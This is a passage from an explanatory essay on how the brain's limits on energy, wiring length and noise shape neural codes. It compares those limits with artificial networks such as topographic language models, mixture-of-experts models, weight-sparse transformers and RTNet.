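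Ali and colleagues switched off the prediction units to check that they mattered. In an intact network, energy use kept falling as a sequence went on, because the network's estimate of its position in the sequence became more certain and it cancelled the next digit more exactly. Without the prediction units, energy use fell after the first image but then levelled off, and the network's prediction remained a blurry average of all the digits. Switching off the same number of other units made little difference. The early drop came from error units inhibiting one another directly, which is faster than sending a signal to a prediction unit and back.

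The emergence of prediction here is not very surprising, because the loss is zero when W h_{t−1} = −x_t, meaning the signals inside the network are an exact negative of the next image. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising preactivation is therefore nearly the same as training the network to predict its input, but they reply that the loss did not require separate prediction and error units. Their reply is fair for the prediction units, which the switching-off experiment supports. The definition of an error unit is looser, since almost any unit attached to a pixel that varies between digits might respond differently to the wrong digit.

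The separation was also weaker with more realistic pictures. Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with small colour photographs of an aeroplane, then a car, then a bird and so on. These networks had 3,072 units, of which on average fewer than two were prediction units and about 179 were error units, though the number of error units varied widely. Removing the few prediction units still stopped energy use from falling.

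### Keeping track of the eyes

People move their eyes about three times a second, and each jump shifts the whole image on the retina, yet the world seems to stay still. Neuroscientists think this is partly because the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to predict what the eyes will see next. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, asked whether this ability, too, could come from saving energy.

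Nortmann and colleagues took photographs of everyday scenes and used a model of human gaze to generate realistic sequences of seven places to look. At each place, their network received the surrounding patch of the photograph, which covered a quarter of the photograph's area. Before each jump, it also received the horizontal and vertical distances the gaze was about to move. The network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units each, and the loss was again the average size of the preactivations. They trained it on 48,236 scenes and tested it on 2,051 others.

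On the new scenes, the network sent inhibition to its input layer that roughly matched the patch about to appear. It used less energy than it would have by subtracting the previous patch, an average patch or an average brightness. It did worse when the researchers shuffled the movement signals, as did a network trained without them. But the inhibition was blurry, and its correlation with a perfect negative of the coming patch was only 0.46.

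The network received only relative gaze movements, such as "40 pixels left", and no one had trained it to report the gaze's position in the photograph. But a linear readout of its hidden units could recover that position, with an R² of 0.91 horizontally and 0.93 vertically (1 would be perfect). Every sequence started at the centre of the scene, so the network could work out the position by adding up the movements, a process called path integration.

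Nortmann and colleagues then switched off the 22 units, out of 4,096, that contributed most to this readout. The network lost its advantage over one trained without movement signals. Its inhibition now resembled the current patch, and its correlation with the coming patch fell to 0.05. Switching off 22 randomly chosen units had no noticeable effect.

For comparison, they trained the same design on two other objectives. One set of networks learned to name the objects in the scene. Another learned by a contrastive method, which makes a network's responses to views of the same scene similar and its responses to different scenes dissimilar. Neither set developed the code for position. But both objectives give little reward for tracking gaze position, because the scene and its objects stay the same wherever the gaze falls. A more informative comparison would be a network trained explicitly to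 predict the next patch, with no energy penalty. Because the energy loss is so close to a prediction loss, I would expect that network to develop the code too.

A language model's ordinary loss rewards prediction even though it includes no penalty for energy use. It does not reward the model for reducing its internal activity when it has predicted the input correctly, so there is little reason to expect the model to cancel expected input, as the brain supposedly does.

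### One neuron, one factor

The need to save energy may also affect what single neurons represent. Some neurons have single selectivity, which means they respond to one thing, such as the animal's location. Others have mixed selectivity and respond to combinations of things. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved that under certain conditions the code that uses the least energy has single selectivity. The proof relies on the constraints that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate and that firing uses energy.

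Take two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. They might be an animal's position from west to east and from south to north. One neuron mixes them, and its firing is

z = 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ + b

Here b is a baseline rate high enough to keep z from going below zero. The first two terms add up to their minimum, −1.4, when e₁ = −1 and e₂ = 1, so b must be 1.4. A neuron that encodes only e₁ fires at e₁ + b and needs a baseline of just 1.

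Whittington and colleagues measure energy by the mean squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Both neurons have a variance of 1/3, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, and both have a mean equal to their baseline:

| Neuron | Baseline | Variance | Mean squared activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ | 1.4 | 0.33 | 1.4² + 0.33 ≈ 2.29 |
| Single, e₁ | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0² + 0.33 ≈ 1.33 |

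The mixed neuron varies no more than the single one, but it uses 72% more energy. A second mixed neuron, firing at 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂ plus a baseline, would complete the code and use as much energy as the first.

The general result follows the same steps. Let M_jk be the weight of factor k in neuron j, let each factor have variance σ² and range from −a to a, and fix the total variance of all the neurons at C. The lowest possible energy for a given M is then

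(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σ |M_jk||M_jl|

where the sum runs over every neuron j and every pair of different factors k and l. The first term is the same for all codes. The second is the price of mixing, and it disappears only if no neuron has a weight on more than one factor.

A brain receives mixtures of such factors, so the paper's second theorem starts from observations x = De, where the matrix D mixes the factors e. A linear readout, x = Wz + b_x, must recover the observations exactly from the neurons' activity z. In the code that uses the least energy, each neuron still represents at most one factor, and every factor has at least one neuron representing it. The current version of the theorem requires that the columns of D be at right angles and of equal length, that firing be nonnegative, that the sum of the squared readout weights be fixed, and that each neuron's activity be a linear function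 of the factors plus a baseline.

The published version omitted the last requirement, that the readout weights have a fixed size, and required only that they be finite. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error. Without a fixed size, no lowest-energy code exists, because a network can always halve its activity and double the weights. The theorem is also false without linearity, and Whittington and colleagues now include a counterexample.

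In the counterexample, four neurons encode the same two factors. Let u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2. One neuron fires when u is positive and another when u is negative, each in proportion to the size of u, and two more do the same for v. Subtracting one neuron's activity from the other's in each pair recovers u or v. No neuron needs a baseline, since each is silent for half the values. All four mix both factors, yet their total energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with the same readout weights.

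Four neurons that carry the positive and negative halves of e₁ and e₂ without mixing them would also use 2/3, so mixing does not save energy in general. When neurons can fall silent in this way, the two codes use the same energy in this example. This is a serious limit, because real neurons do fall silent, and so do artificial units that compute max(0, z).

The evidence for such networks comes from simulations. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks to turn one mixture of six independent factors into another, with penalties on activity and on weights. The hidden units became selective for single factors, but removing any one of the constraints made them respond to mixtures again. A penalty that only encouraged sparse activity did not produce this selectivity. In deeper networks that received nonlinear mixtures, the early layers stayed mixed while the later ones separated the factors.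 The tendency extends beyond the cases the theorem covers, though nobody has proved how far.

### When mixing is cheaper

Even among linear codes, the result depends on which combinations of factor values occur. The mixed neuron needed a baseline of 1.4 only because e₁ can be at its lowest while e₂ is at its highest. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found that neurons specialise when the factors' extreme values can occur together, even if the factors are statistically related, and may mix when those combinations are missing.

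A variation on the example shows why. Let e₁ and e₂ still range from −1 to 1, but suppose that their absolute values never add up to more than 1 and that all combinations within this limit are equally likely. The factors are still uncorrelated. The lowest value of 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ is now −0.8, so the mixed neuron needs a baseline of only 0.8, while the single neuron still needs 1. Each neuron's activity has a variance of 1/6. The mean squared activity is about 0.81 for the mixed neuron and 1.17 for the single one, so mixing now uses less energy.

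Something similar may explain why grid cells' firing patterns sometimes warp towards places where an animal finds rewards and sometimes do not. Whittington and colleagues trained networks to track both a position and the location of objects. When the objects moved between sessions, one group of units developed grid-like patterns and a separate group responded to nearby objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grids warped towards them. In the experiment where real grid cells warped, the rats had been running the same routes between rewards, so their position and behaviour could no longer vary independently.

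The theorem also assumes at least as many neurons as factors. With fewer neurons, some have to represent several factors. A brain may also have good reasons to mix factors even though mixing uses more energy. Whittington and colleagues point to cells in the fruit fly's brain that combine smells almost at random, which lets a simple readout respond to particular combinations. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning and decisions, may mix factors for the same reason.

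Language models meet few of the theorem's conditions. Developers commonly penalise large weights but rarely penalise activity, and many of the numbers inside these models can be negative. The energy argument therefore gives no reason to expect units that each represent one thing. Some may still appear. Whittington and colleagues note that researchers have found interpretable single units in vision networks trained without these constraints.

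### AI's electricity bill

Computers, like brains, use much of their energy to move information. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory takes about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. *Neuromorphic engineering* gives a ratio of only about a thousand to one for loading a single byte from memory on another chip. The ratio depends on the memory and the size of the numbers, and data centres save energy by fetching a weight once and using it for many requests.

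In an ordinary language model, every token passes through nearly all the weights, and each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. A model with N weights therefore needs about 2N operations per token, and its energy per token is roughly

E ≈ 2Nε

where ε is the energy per operation, including the movement of data. With 100 billion weights and an illustrative ε of one picojoule, a trillionth of a joule, this comes to 0.2 joules. Nothing in the formula depends on what the token is. A unit whose output is zero usually costs as much as a busy one, because the hardware multiplies by the zero anyway. A brain saves energy when its neurons fall silent, but a network on standard hardware mostly does not.

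Comparisons of the total energy used by a brain and an AI model depend on what is counted. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. A 20-watt brain uses that much in about 43 seconds, but most of that energy would be used whether or not the person was working on the question. If focused thought adds 5%, or one watt, 864 joules would power the added activity for more than 14 minutes. None of these figures includes the energy used to train the model or raise the person.

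Energy use matters to an AI's traits only if it affects training, and in the usual set-up it does not. The update rule uses the slopes of the loss and does not include energy use, so every update would stay the same if the price of electricity doubled halfway through a run. A power shortage also does not affect a trained model the way a food shortage affects a mouse. The data centre answers fewer requests, or its operators switch to a model that uses less power, but the weights do not adjust to use less.

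Energy use does influence developers when they choose a network's design, before training begins. One popular design is the mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral, a model that the French company Mistral AI described in 2024, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token, so about 13 billion of its 47 billion weights are active at a time. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper on how brains grow, compares such designs to the way larger primate brains keep long-range connections for a smaller fraction of their neurons.

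This saving affects what the model learns, since the experts and the router train together and different experts receive different tokens. Developers often add a term to the loss that spreads tokens evenly, because otherwise a few experts would process most of them while the chips holding the others sat idle. That term is a real counterpart to the brain's energy constraint because it builds a hardware limit into the loss, but its effects need not resemble those in the brain. Mixtral's developers looked for experts that specialized in subjects such as biology or philosophy and found no clear pattern. The router seemed to respond more to syntax.

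A mixture-of-experts model also uses a fixed amount of computation per token, whereas the brain spends energy on each spike. Mixtral uses two experts per layer for every token, whether the token is the obvious end of a common phrase or the hardest step of a proof. Its training doesn't reward using fewer experts on easy tokens, so it lacks the incentive that led the networks of Ali and Nortmann to cancel predictable signals.

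## The length of the brain's wiring

To send signals to a distant region of the brain, a neuron must grow a long axon, keep it alive and pump ions back across its membrane after every spike. The axon also takes up space in proportion to its length and the square of its diameter. Thicker axons carry signals faster. In those with an insulating sheath, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so halving the delay over a given distance takes about four times the volume. In *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (2023), Hayward, Huo and colleagues simulated the brains of 280 young adults and got the best match to brain scans when signals travelled at about 13 metres per second. At that speed, a 10-centimetre connection causes a delay of nearly 8 milliseconds.

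Given these constraints, we would expect most connections to be short. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (Stiso and Bassett, 2018) reviews evidence that this is true in several species. But every brain also has some long connections, which account for a good deal of its wiring.

### Brains could use less wire

There are two ways to shorten a network's wiring. One is to move the neurons while keeping all their connections. The other is to leave the neurons in place and replace long connections with short ones. Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, tried both on a computer, using data on 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and 95 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex.

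The best layout found for the worm's neurons used 48% less wire than the real one, and the best layout found for the monkey's cortical areas used 32% less. The monkey's figure is probably too high, because cortical areas differ in size and a large one can't trade places with a small one. When only areas within 5% of each other in size could swap, the reduction fell to 12.5%.

Hayward and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Rearranging 82 brain regions saved 21.6% of the wiring on average, but only 3.4% when the regions that swapped had to be of similar volume. The second figure may be too low, because such a strict rule leaves few swaps to try. Even so, it suggests that human brain regions are arranged fairly economically, given their connections.

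Replacing long connections with short ones could save far more, up to 90% of the wire in Kaiser and Hilgetag's data, but signals would then need more steps. If ten regions sit in a row, one centimetre apart, connecting each to its neighbours takes 9 centimetres of wire, and a signal between two random regions needs 3.7 steps on average. Connecting all of them to the fifth region instead takes 25 centimetres but reduces the average to 1.8 steps. Kaiser and Hilgetag found that real nervous systems come close to the smallest possible number of steps, but not to the shortest possible wiring. In models that Stiso and Bassett review, minimizing only the number of steps produces one giant hub, like the fifth region here, while minimizing both steps and wire produces several hubs of different sizes, as found in brains.

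Long connections may also help the brain switch flexibly between tasks. In Hayward's simulations, the shorter layouts made synchrony across the brain about 20% less variable on average, and neuroscientists associate that variability with flexible switching. The simulations didn't include any tasks, though, so this benefit is conjecture.

### A price on distance

In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues built this trade-off into training, in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links*. They gave every unit of a recurrent network a fixed position in three-dimensional space and trained the network on the loss

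L_total = L_task + γ Σ |W_ij| D_ij C_ij

Here W_ij is the weight of the connection between units i and j, D_ij is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. The last factor, C_ij, is their communicability, which measures how easily signals can get from one to the other by any route. To calculate it, the researchers rescale the matrix of weights so that the most strongly connected units don't dominate, call the result A, and take

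C = e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

Each entry of A² adds up all the two-step routes between a pair of units, each entry of A³ all the three-step routes, and so on, with routes of more steps counting for less. The penalty is therefore highest for a strong, long connection between units already linked by many other routes.

In the main task, a network received the location of a goal in one corner of a grid, stored it through a delay and then chose which of two moves led closer to the goal. The trained networks were modular. They were also small-world, meaning that units formed tight clusters but any two units were only a few connections apart. Units with similar functions lay close together. A single penalty produced all of these features, which are also found in primate cortex.

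A penalty on connection strength alone can also make networks modular, but Sheeran and colleagues found that it allows many different modular arrangements, whereas the full spatial penalty allows only a narrow range. They found this in ordinary recurrent networks and in networks of spiking units that learned to recognise spoken digits, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one task or on graded outputs. *Paying the Price for Reach* applied the same penalty to networks that learned which foods were safe in which season. Moderate penalties produced modular, small-world networks that still did the task well.

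### Networks laid out like a human cortex

An evenly spaced box of units has no anatomy. Beyh and colleagues instead used the measured distances between 100 regions of the human cortex, in the memory experiment whose controls showed that a smooth but anatomically wrong layout accounts for part of the match to brain scans. They trained 100 networks of each kind:

| Networks | Accuracy (chance is 33%) | Training rounds needed | Match to brain scans, in standard deviations above chance | Fit to the cortical hierarchy (adjusted R²) |
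|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial constraint | 92% | 4,019 | about 0 | 0.04 |
| Restricted input and output | 74% | 21,150 | about 0 | 0.04 |
| Restricted input and output, real distances | 76% | 11,729 | 5.5 | 0.49 |

All three kinds had the same penalty on large weights. The third also had a geometry term in its loss, proportional to

1 − r(W, S), where S_ij = 1 − D_ij / D̄

D̄ is the average distance between regions, and r is the correlation, over all pairs of regions, between the weight of their connection and their closeness S. The term favors weights that decrease with distance, but it doesn't penalize wiring itself, since a long connection with a strongly negative weight lowers the term. The experiment therefore tests how the brain's layout affects a network and provides little evidence about the effects of saving wire.

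The real distances nearly halved the training time of networks with restricted input and output. Beyh and colleagues call this a learning advantage, but it offset only part of the slowdown caused by the restriction, and the unconstrained networks still learned almost three times as fast. The two-point gain in accuracy is small compared with the differences between individual networks.

The last column concerns the cortex's main hierarchy, which runs from regions for the senses and movement to regions for more abstract thought. The researchers tested how well a network's five main patterns of activity could predict each region's position in this hierarchy. The networks with real distances came fairly close to the brain scans, which scored 0.68. Beyh and colleagues stress that they never gave the networks this hierarchy, but they did fix its two ends by feeding input into visual regions and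 taking answers from the default-mode network, a group of association regions at the top. According to Stiso and Bassett, the two ends also lie about as far apart as the cortex allows, so the distances carry information about the hierarchy. The second kind of network had the same fixed ends but scored only 0.04, so fixing the ends was not enough. This suggests that distance and the placement of input and output can together produce the hierarchy.

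During training, the weights first came to resemble the brain's geometry, while accuracy was still zero and the match to brain scans was no better than chance. The match to the scans rose next. As the networks mastered the task, their weights moved partly away from the geometry, and they developed hubs and more long connections. At the same moderate level of resemblance to the geometry, the match to the scans was 1.5 standard deviations above chance early in training and 6.3 late in training. This fits the evidence that real nervous systems also don't fully minimize wiring length.

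*Cortically Embedded RNNs* (Sevenster, 2025) suggests that wiring constraints may also explain why people's brains spread difficult tasks over many distant regions. The networks in the paper also had built-in differences between the neurons of different regions, so distance may not be the only cause.

It is less clear whether real geometry helps a network perform. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) placed units at the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. On three decision tasks, these networks were more accurate than networks on an artificial grid. Starting weights derived from the neurons' recorded activity helped even more, and they helped just as much when the researchers broke the link between a neuron's weights and its position. But several of the less constrained networks stayed near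 chance on two of the tasks. The unconstrained networks of Beyh and colleagues learned a demanding memory task, so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

### Why ordinary networks have no maps

Much of the cortex has topography, an arrangement in which neighbouring neurons do similar jobs. In the visual cortex, the preferred angle of neurons changes smoothly from place to place, and further along there are patches that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. An ordinary network has no such maps, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose that a layer computes

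y = W₂ f(W₁x)

where f acts on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a different order. If every unit takes its weights along, the output becomes

W₂Pᵀ f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

which is the same as before. The loss is therefore equal for every possible order of the units, and training has no reason to prefer one in which neighbours are alike. In a brain, swapping two neurons would change the length of all their connections.

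Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, gave a small language model a reason to prefer some orders. They placed the 784 units of each layer on a 28-by-28 grid and added a spatial term to the loss for each layer k:

SL_k = ½ (1 − corr(r_k, d_k))

For pairs of units within small neighbourhoods, r_k contains the correlations between their activity across texts, and d_k contains the inverse of the distances between them. The term is small when closer units respond more alike than distant ones. The researchers use similarity between neighbours in place of wire length, because putting neurons with similar jobs together is thought to shorten the wiring.

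Clusters of some kind were bound to appear, since the loss rewards them directly. The interesting result is that some patches preferred verbs and others nouns, as in human cortex. The model scored 0.48 on Moran's I, a measure of clustering that is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 for very smooth patches. An otherwise identical model without the spatial term scored 0.11. In a second test, clustering was strong for concrete words (0.80) and weak for abstract ones (0.23), which also agrees with a study of people.

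The comparison with brain scans is less impressive than it looks, because blurring accounts for some of the models' scores. A scan blurs the activity of many neurons together, so Rathi and colleagues blurred their models' activity in the same way. This raised the topographic model's score to 0.81, compared with 0.96 for the human scans, but it also raised the score of the control, which has no map, to 0.60.

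*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds space into the model's design instead of its loss. Language models usually rely on attention, which determines how much each token draws on the others. Each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more the first token draws on the second. *Topoformer* lays both lists out on grids and matches each number in the key with a local pool of numbers in the query. It also lets the results of attention mix only with their neighbours. The model developed maps that separated animate from inanimate meanings, concrete from abstract ones, and visual from motor ones. Its maps for grammar were much weaker.

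Rathi and colleagues tested this model on verbs and nouns and found a smooth arrangement but no significant patches for either. The model had learned from less text and had a simpler form of attention, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods. But the result does show that similar neighbours don't guarantee the maps that people have.

A third method, used in *TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025), arranges each layer's weights as a sheet and rewards the network for keeping the sheet similar to a blurred copy of itself. In a vision network trained this way, the patches that responded to faces and bodies largely overlapped, while those that responded to scenes lay elsewhere, as in the brain. Networks trained this way also kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones when the researchers deleted the smallest weights.

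Maps usually reduce accuracy, though often not by much. Rathi and colleagues' model scored 0.71 on a test of grammar, against 0.76 for its control, but did slightly better on GLUE, a collection of other language tasks (0.68 against 0.65). *Topoformer* scored 75.3 out of 100 on GLUE. A control with the same simplified attention scored 76.9, and one with standard attention 78.1. In Deb and colleagues' most direct comparison, a vision network lost 3% with their method, while an earlier topographic method lost 6%. At the strongest setting, the loss grew to 25%.

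### Why units in spatial networks mix

Achterberg and colleagues describe the code in their spatial networks as both energy-efficient and mixed-selective, while Whittington and colleagues' theorem says that the code using the least energy has single selectivity. These results are compatible because a code can be efficient without using the least possible energy, and because the two kinds of network are penalized for different things. The theorem assumes a penalty on firing, whereas the spatial penalty applies to connections between the network's own units but not to the connections that bring in the input. Every unit can therefore receive the goal and both options without penalty, so it saves no wire by responding to only one of them.

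The spatial networks also have to combine what they receive, which the theorem doesn't require. Suppose that a goal lies to the left or the right (g = −1 or 1), that a network is offered a move in one direction (c = −1 or 1), and that it should accept when the two match. The correct answer is then y = gc, with 1 for accept and −1 for reject. If every unit responded to g alone or to c alone, and the output simply added them up, the answer would have the form

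y = f(g) + h(c)

Any such sum gives the two matching cases the same total as the two mismatching cases, because both totals contain f(1), f(−1), h(1) and h(−1) once each. The correct totals are 2 and −2, so no such sum can get all four cases right, however complicated f and h are, and some unit has to respond to a combination of the two inputs.

A brain's input connections use resources too, so the mixing in these networks isn't good evidence that saving wire causes mixing in the cortex. A better test would penalize both firing and all connections in the same network, and compare tasks that require reproducing the inputs with tasks that require combining them.

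### Does any behaviour depend on wire?

Maps, patches of similar neurons, a predominance of short connections and the particular form that modules take all depend on a penalty for longer connections. We should not expect these traits in an AI system whose training ignores distance, although modules in general do not depend on that penalty.

Behaviours that depend on wiring length are much harder to find. The networks with spatial constraints did the same tasks as the others, sometimes a little worse. A map can't by itself change what a network does. The grid positions in a topographic language model are only labels, so reassigning them at random would destroy the map without changing any of the model's answers. The spatial term can affect behaviour only by changing the weights that training produces, as it presumably did when Rathi and colleagues' model became slightly worse at grammar.

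Position in the brain has physical effects, which are easiest to see in injury and disease. A stroke kills tissue in one place, and because many of the neurons that respond to faces lie together, a small injury can leave a person unable to recognise faces but able to see most other things. Stiso and Bassett describe how seizures also spread through the brain in consistent spatial patterns. A language model has no counterpart to either effect, because units next to each other in its files need not have anything in common.

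### Distance on chips

Distance does matter to the hardware that runs AI. Engineers who lay out chips face the same problem as a growing brain, and neuroscientists have borrowed one of their rules. Rent's rule relates the number of components N in a block to the number of connections T that cross its boundary:

T = tNᵖ

where t and p are constants. If p is 0.75, for example, a block with 16 times as many components has only 8 times as many connections to the outside. Stiso and Bassett report that researchers have used this kind of scaling to study how efficiently brains are laid out, in species from mice to humans.

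Moving data takes a lot of energy, so developers who split a large model across several chips try to put the parts that exchange the most data on chips with the fastest links. Kaiser and Hilgetag's program rearranged the worm's nervous system in much the same way, moving its parts but keeping the connections between them. A better arrangement across chips saves time and electricity but doesn't change the model's calculations, so training gets no signal to shorten any connections.

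By contrast, researchers can directly limit the number of connections during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with transformers, the networks behind most language models, which they trained to predict computer code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they tightened the limit until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. The connections had no length, so the constraint only partly resembles the brain's limited supply of wiring.

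Gao and colleagues wanted to make the models easier to understand. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One circuit uses only nine connections to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. One unit detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and attention copies the kind of mark to the place where the quoted text ends.

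Another circuit tracks whether one list lies inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in the sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The two kinds of model may therefore solve this problem in much the same way, despite their very different wiring.

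Many units in these circuits represent one recognisable thing, though some still mix several. Here a limit on connections seems to have pushed units toward representing one thing, the opposite of what happened in Achterberg's networks. One likely reason is that Gao and colleagues also limited the input connections, so a unit could no longer receive every input without restriction. They also limited how many units could be active at once, which may have contributed. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

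Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. This is partly because training leaves many of their units unused, which better methods might fix. The other reason is that the hardware saves little when connections are missing, just as it saves little when units are silent. A brain saves material, space and energy with every connection it does without, but removing most of a model's connections currently raises the developer's computing costs.

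## Noise in neurons and muscles

A neuron that receives the same input twice rarely responds in exactly the same way. Some of the difference comes from whatever else the brain was doing at the time. The rest is noise, random disturbance that is not part of any signal.

Noise enters the nervous system at every stage. Photons reach the eye at random moments, which limits how well anyone can see in dim light. A neuron's electrical signals depend on ion channels, proteins that open and close at random because of heat. A thick axon has so many channels that their random openings and closings average out. In an axon less than 0.3 micrometres across, one sodium channel opening by chance can set off a false spike. Below about 0.1 micrometres, false spikes are so common that the axon is useless. The thinnest axons in nature are about that size, so noise limits how much wiring fits into a skull.

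Synapses are even less reliable. A small synapse typically releases either one packet of about 2,000 transmitter molecules or none in response to a spike. According to The Transmitter, up to 90% of spikes can fail to trigger a release. Synapses regulate how often they release, so these failures may not all be noise. But even when a synapse releases a packet, the response in the receiving cell commonly varies by more than 20% of its average size.

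The noise in a muscle's force, measured as its standard deviation, is roughly proportional to the force itself. This is because strong contractions recruit motor neurons that each control many fibres and fire slowly, so the twitches they produce don't blend into a steady pull.

The brain reduces noise mainly by averaging. If N neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, the total signal grows with N but the noise only with √N, so 100 neurons are ten times as reliable as one. Averaging doesn't help with noise that the neurons share. A little noise can also be useful. With some noise added, a signal too weak to bring a neuron to its threshold by itself will sometimes make it fire, and the stronger the signal, the more often this happens.

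Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the variability in behaviour is due to noise. Some argue that in complex tasks most of it comes from the brain's imperfect methods of inference. The amount of noise also isn't fixed. In *Endogenous Precision of the Number Sense* (2026), Arthur Prat-Carrabin and Michael Woodford had people estimate or compare numbers of items. Their judgements became less precise when the numbers came from a wider range, though less than proportionally, and the pattern differed between the two tasks. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford explain this as a trade-off between the reward for precision and the neural activity it requires.

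### Smooth movement

A hand can reach a cup in infinitely many ways, but people nearly always move it along a gently curved path, and its speed rises and falls symmetrically. Older theories held that the brain minimizes jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, but didn't explain why it would. The 1998 minimum-variance theory explains these movements using only the noise in motor commands. It assumes that this noise has a standard deviation proportional to the command's size, and that the brain chooses the commands that make the hand's final position vary least.

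A simplified case shows why this favours gentle commands. Suppose that a movement of length D is the sum of N commands u₁ to u_N, and that each has noise with standard deviation k|uᵢ|. The variance of the final position is then

k²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_N²)

Covering a distance D with a single burst gives a variance of k²D². Spreading the distance evenly over N commands reduces the variance to k²D²/N, so four equal commands halve the standard deviation. A real arm also has inertia and has to stop at the target. In simulations that include these constraints, the least variable movement speeds up and slows down gradually, as people's movements do.

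The theory also explains why accuracy takes time. According to Fitts's law, the time T that people need to hit a target of width W at distance A is

T = a + b log₂(2A/W)

where a and b are constants, so every halving of the target adds the same amount of time. The simulated arm followed this law. When it traced an ellipse, it slowed down at the bends much as people do. Human hand speed varies roughly with the cube root of the path's radius of curvature, an exponent of 0.33, and the simulation gave 0.32. Halving or doubling the arm's inertia hardly changed the shape of its movements.

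Noise favors smooth movement here because it is larger for stronger commands. If it were equally large for weak and strong commands, error would build up with time, and the most accurate movement would be the fastest one, with full force followed by full braking. That is also the quickest way to the target when there is no noise, so training a simulated robot without noise and rewarding it only for arriving early does not favor gentle movement. The robot might still move gently if engineers penalize jerky motion to spare the motors, which is a counterpart constraint, or train it to copy people. The 1998 simulations calculated the best commands directly and did not compare networks trained with and without noise, so they show that this kind of noise is sufficient for smooth movement but not that it is necessary.

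### Choices, speed and confidence

People who see the same blurred picture twice may give two different answers, and they generally do better with more time. Psychologists explain both facts with drift-diffusion models, which *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* describes as a random walk towards one of several boundaries. Each boundary stands for an answer, and the walk drifts towards the correct one as evidence comes in. With two boundaries at distance a from the start, an average drift v and noise of size s, the standard results are

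P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

mean time = (a/v) tanh(av/s²)

With v = s = 1, boundaries at a distance of 1 give 88% accuracy in an average of 0.76 time units. Moving them out to 2 raises accuracy to 98%, but the decision takes 2.5 times as long. As s approaches zero, accuracy approaches 100% at any boundary distance, so waiting longer stops improving it.

Networks without noise can be both fast and accurate, at least on an easy task. In *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks*, small networks learned to respond to a target that appeared on the left or right after a cue. Once fully trained, they responded at the earliest possible instant and made no errors. Before training was complete, their response times depended on how well the cue predicted the target, as people's do. Incomplete learning was enough to produce this pattern, so it evidently doesn't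 require noise. Noise in the input alone would restore the trade-off between speed and accuracy, because even a perfectly reliable machine would do better by looking longer at a flickering, grainy picture.

RTNet, a neural network that Farshad Rafiei, Medha Shekhar and Dobromir Rahnev introduced in 2024, can take a picture as input, unlike drift-diffusion models. Each of its weights is a probability distribution rather than a single number. RTNet processes the same image repeatedly, drawing new weights each time, and adds up the evidence for each answer until one total reaches a threshold. With fixed weights, every pass would produce the same evidence, so repeating it would add no information. A higher threshold makes the network slower and more accurate. On individual images of handwritten digits, its accuracy, response times and confidence correlated with those of 60 people.

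When shown the same stimulus several times, RTNet still tends to change its answers less often than people do, according to the follow-up study *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*. The study also tuned two settings to match the average performance of its human subjects, so a match in overall speed and accuracy is weaker evidence than a match on particular images.

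A network can have graded confidence without internal noise. An ordinary image classifier assigns a probability to each possible answer. *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items*, a 2023 study of learning, used the entropy of those probabilities to measure a network's confidence and model how long people took to respond. This is the same H that measured the information a neuron carries, extended to more than two outcomes. Two answers at 50% each give an entropy of 1 bit, while 90% and 10% give 0.47 bits, and the lower entropy means more confidence. Training on ambiguous examples produces graded confidence because the network lowers its loss by spreading its probabilities across answers.

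### Turning down a good bet

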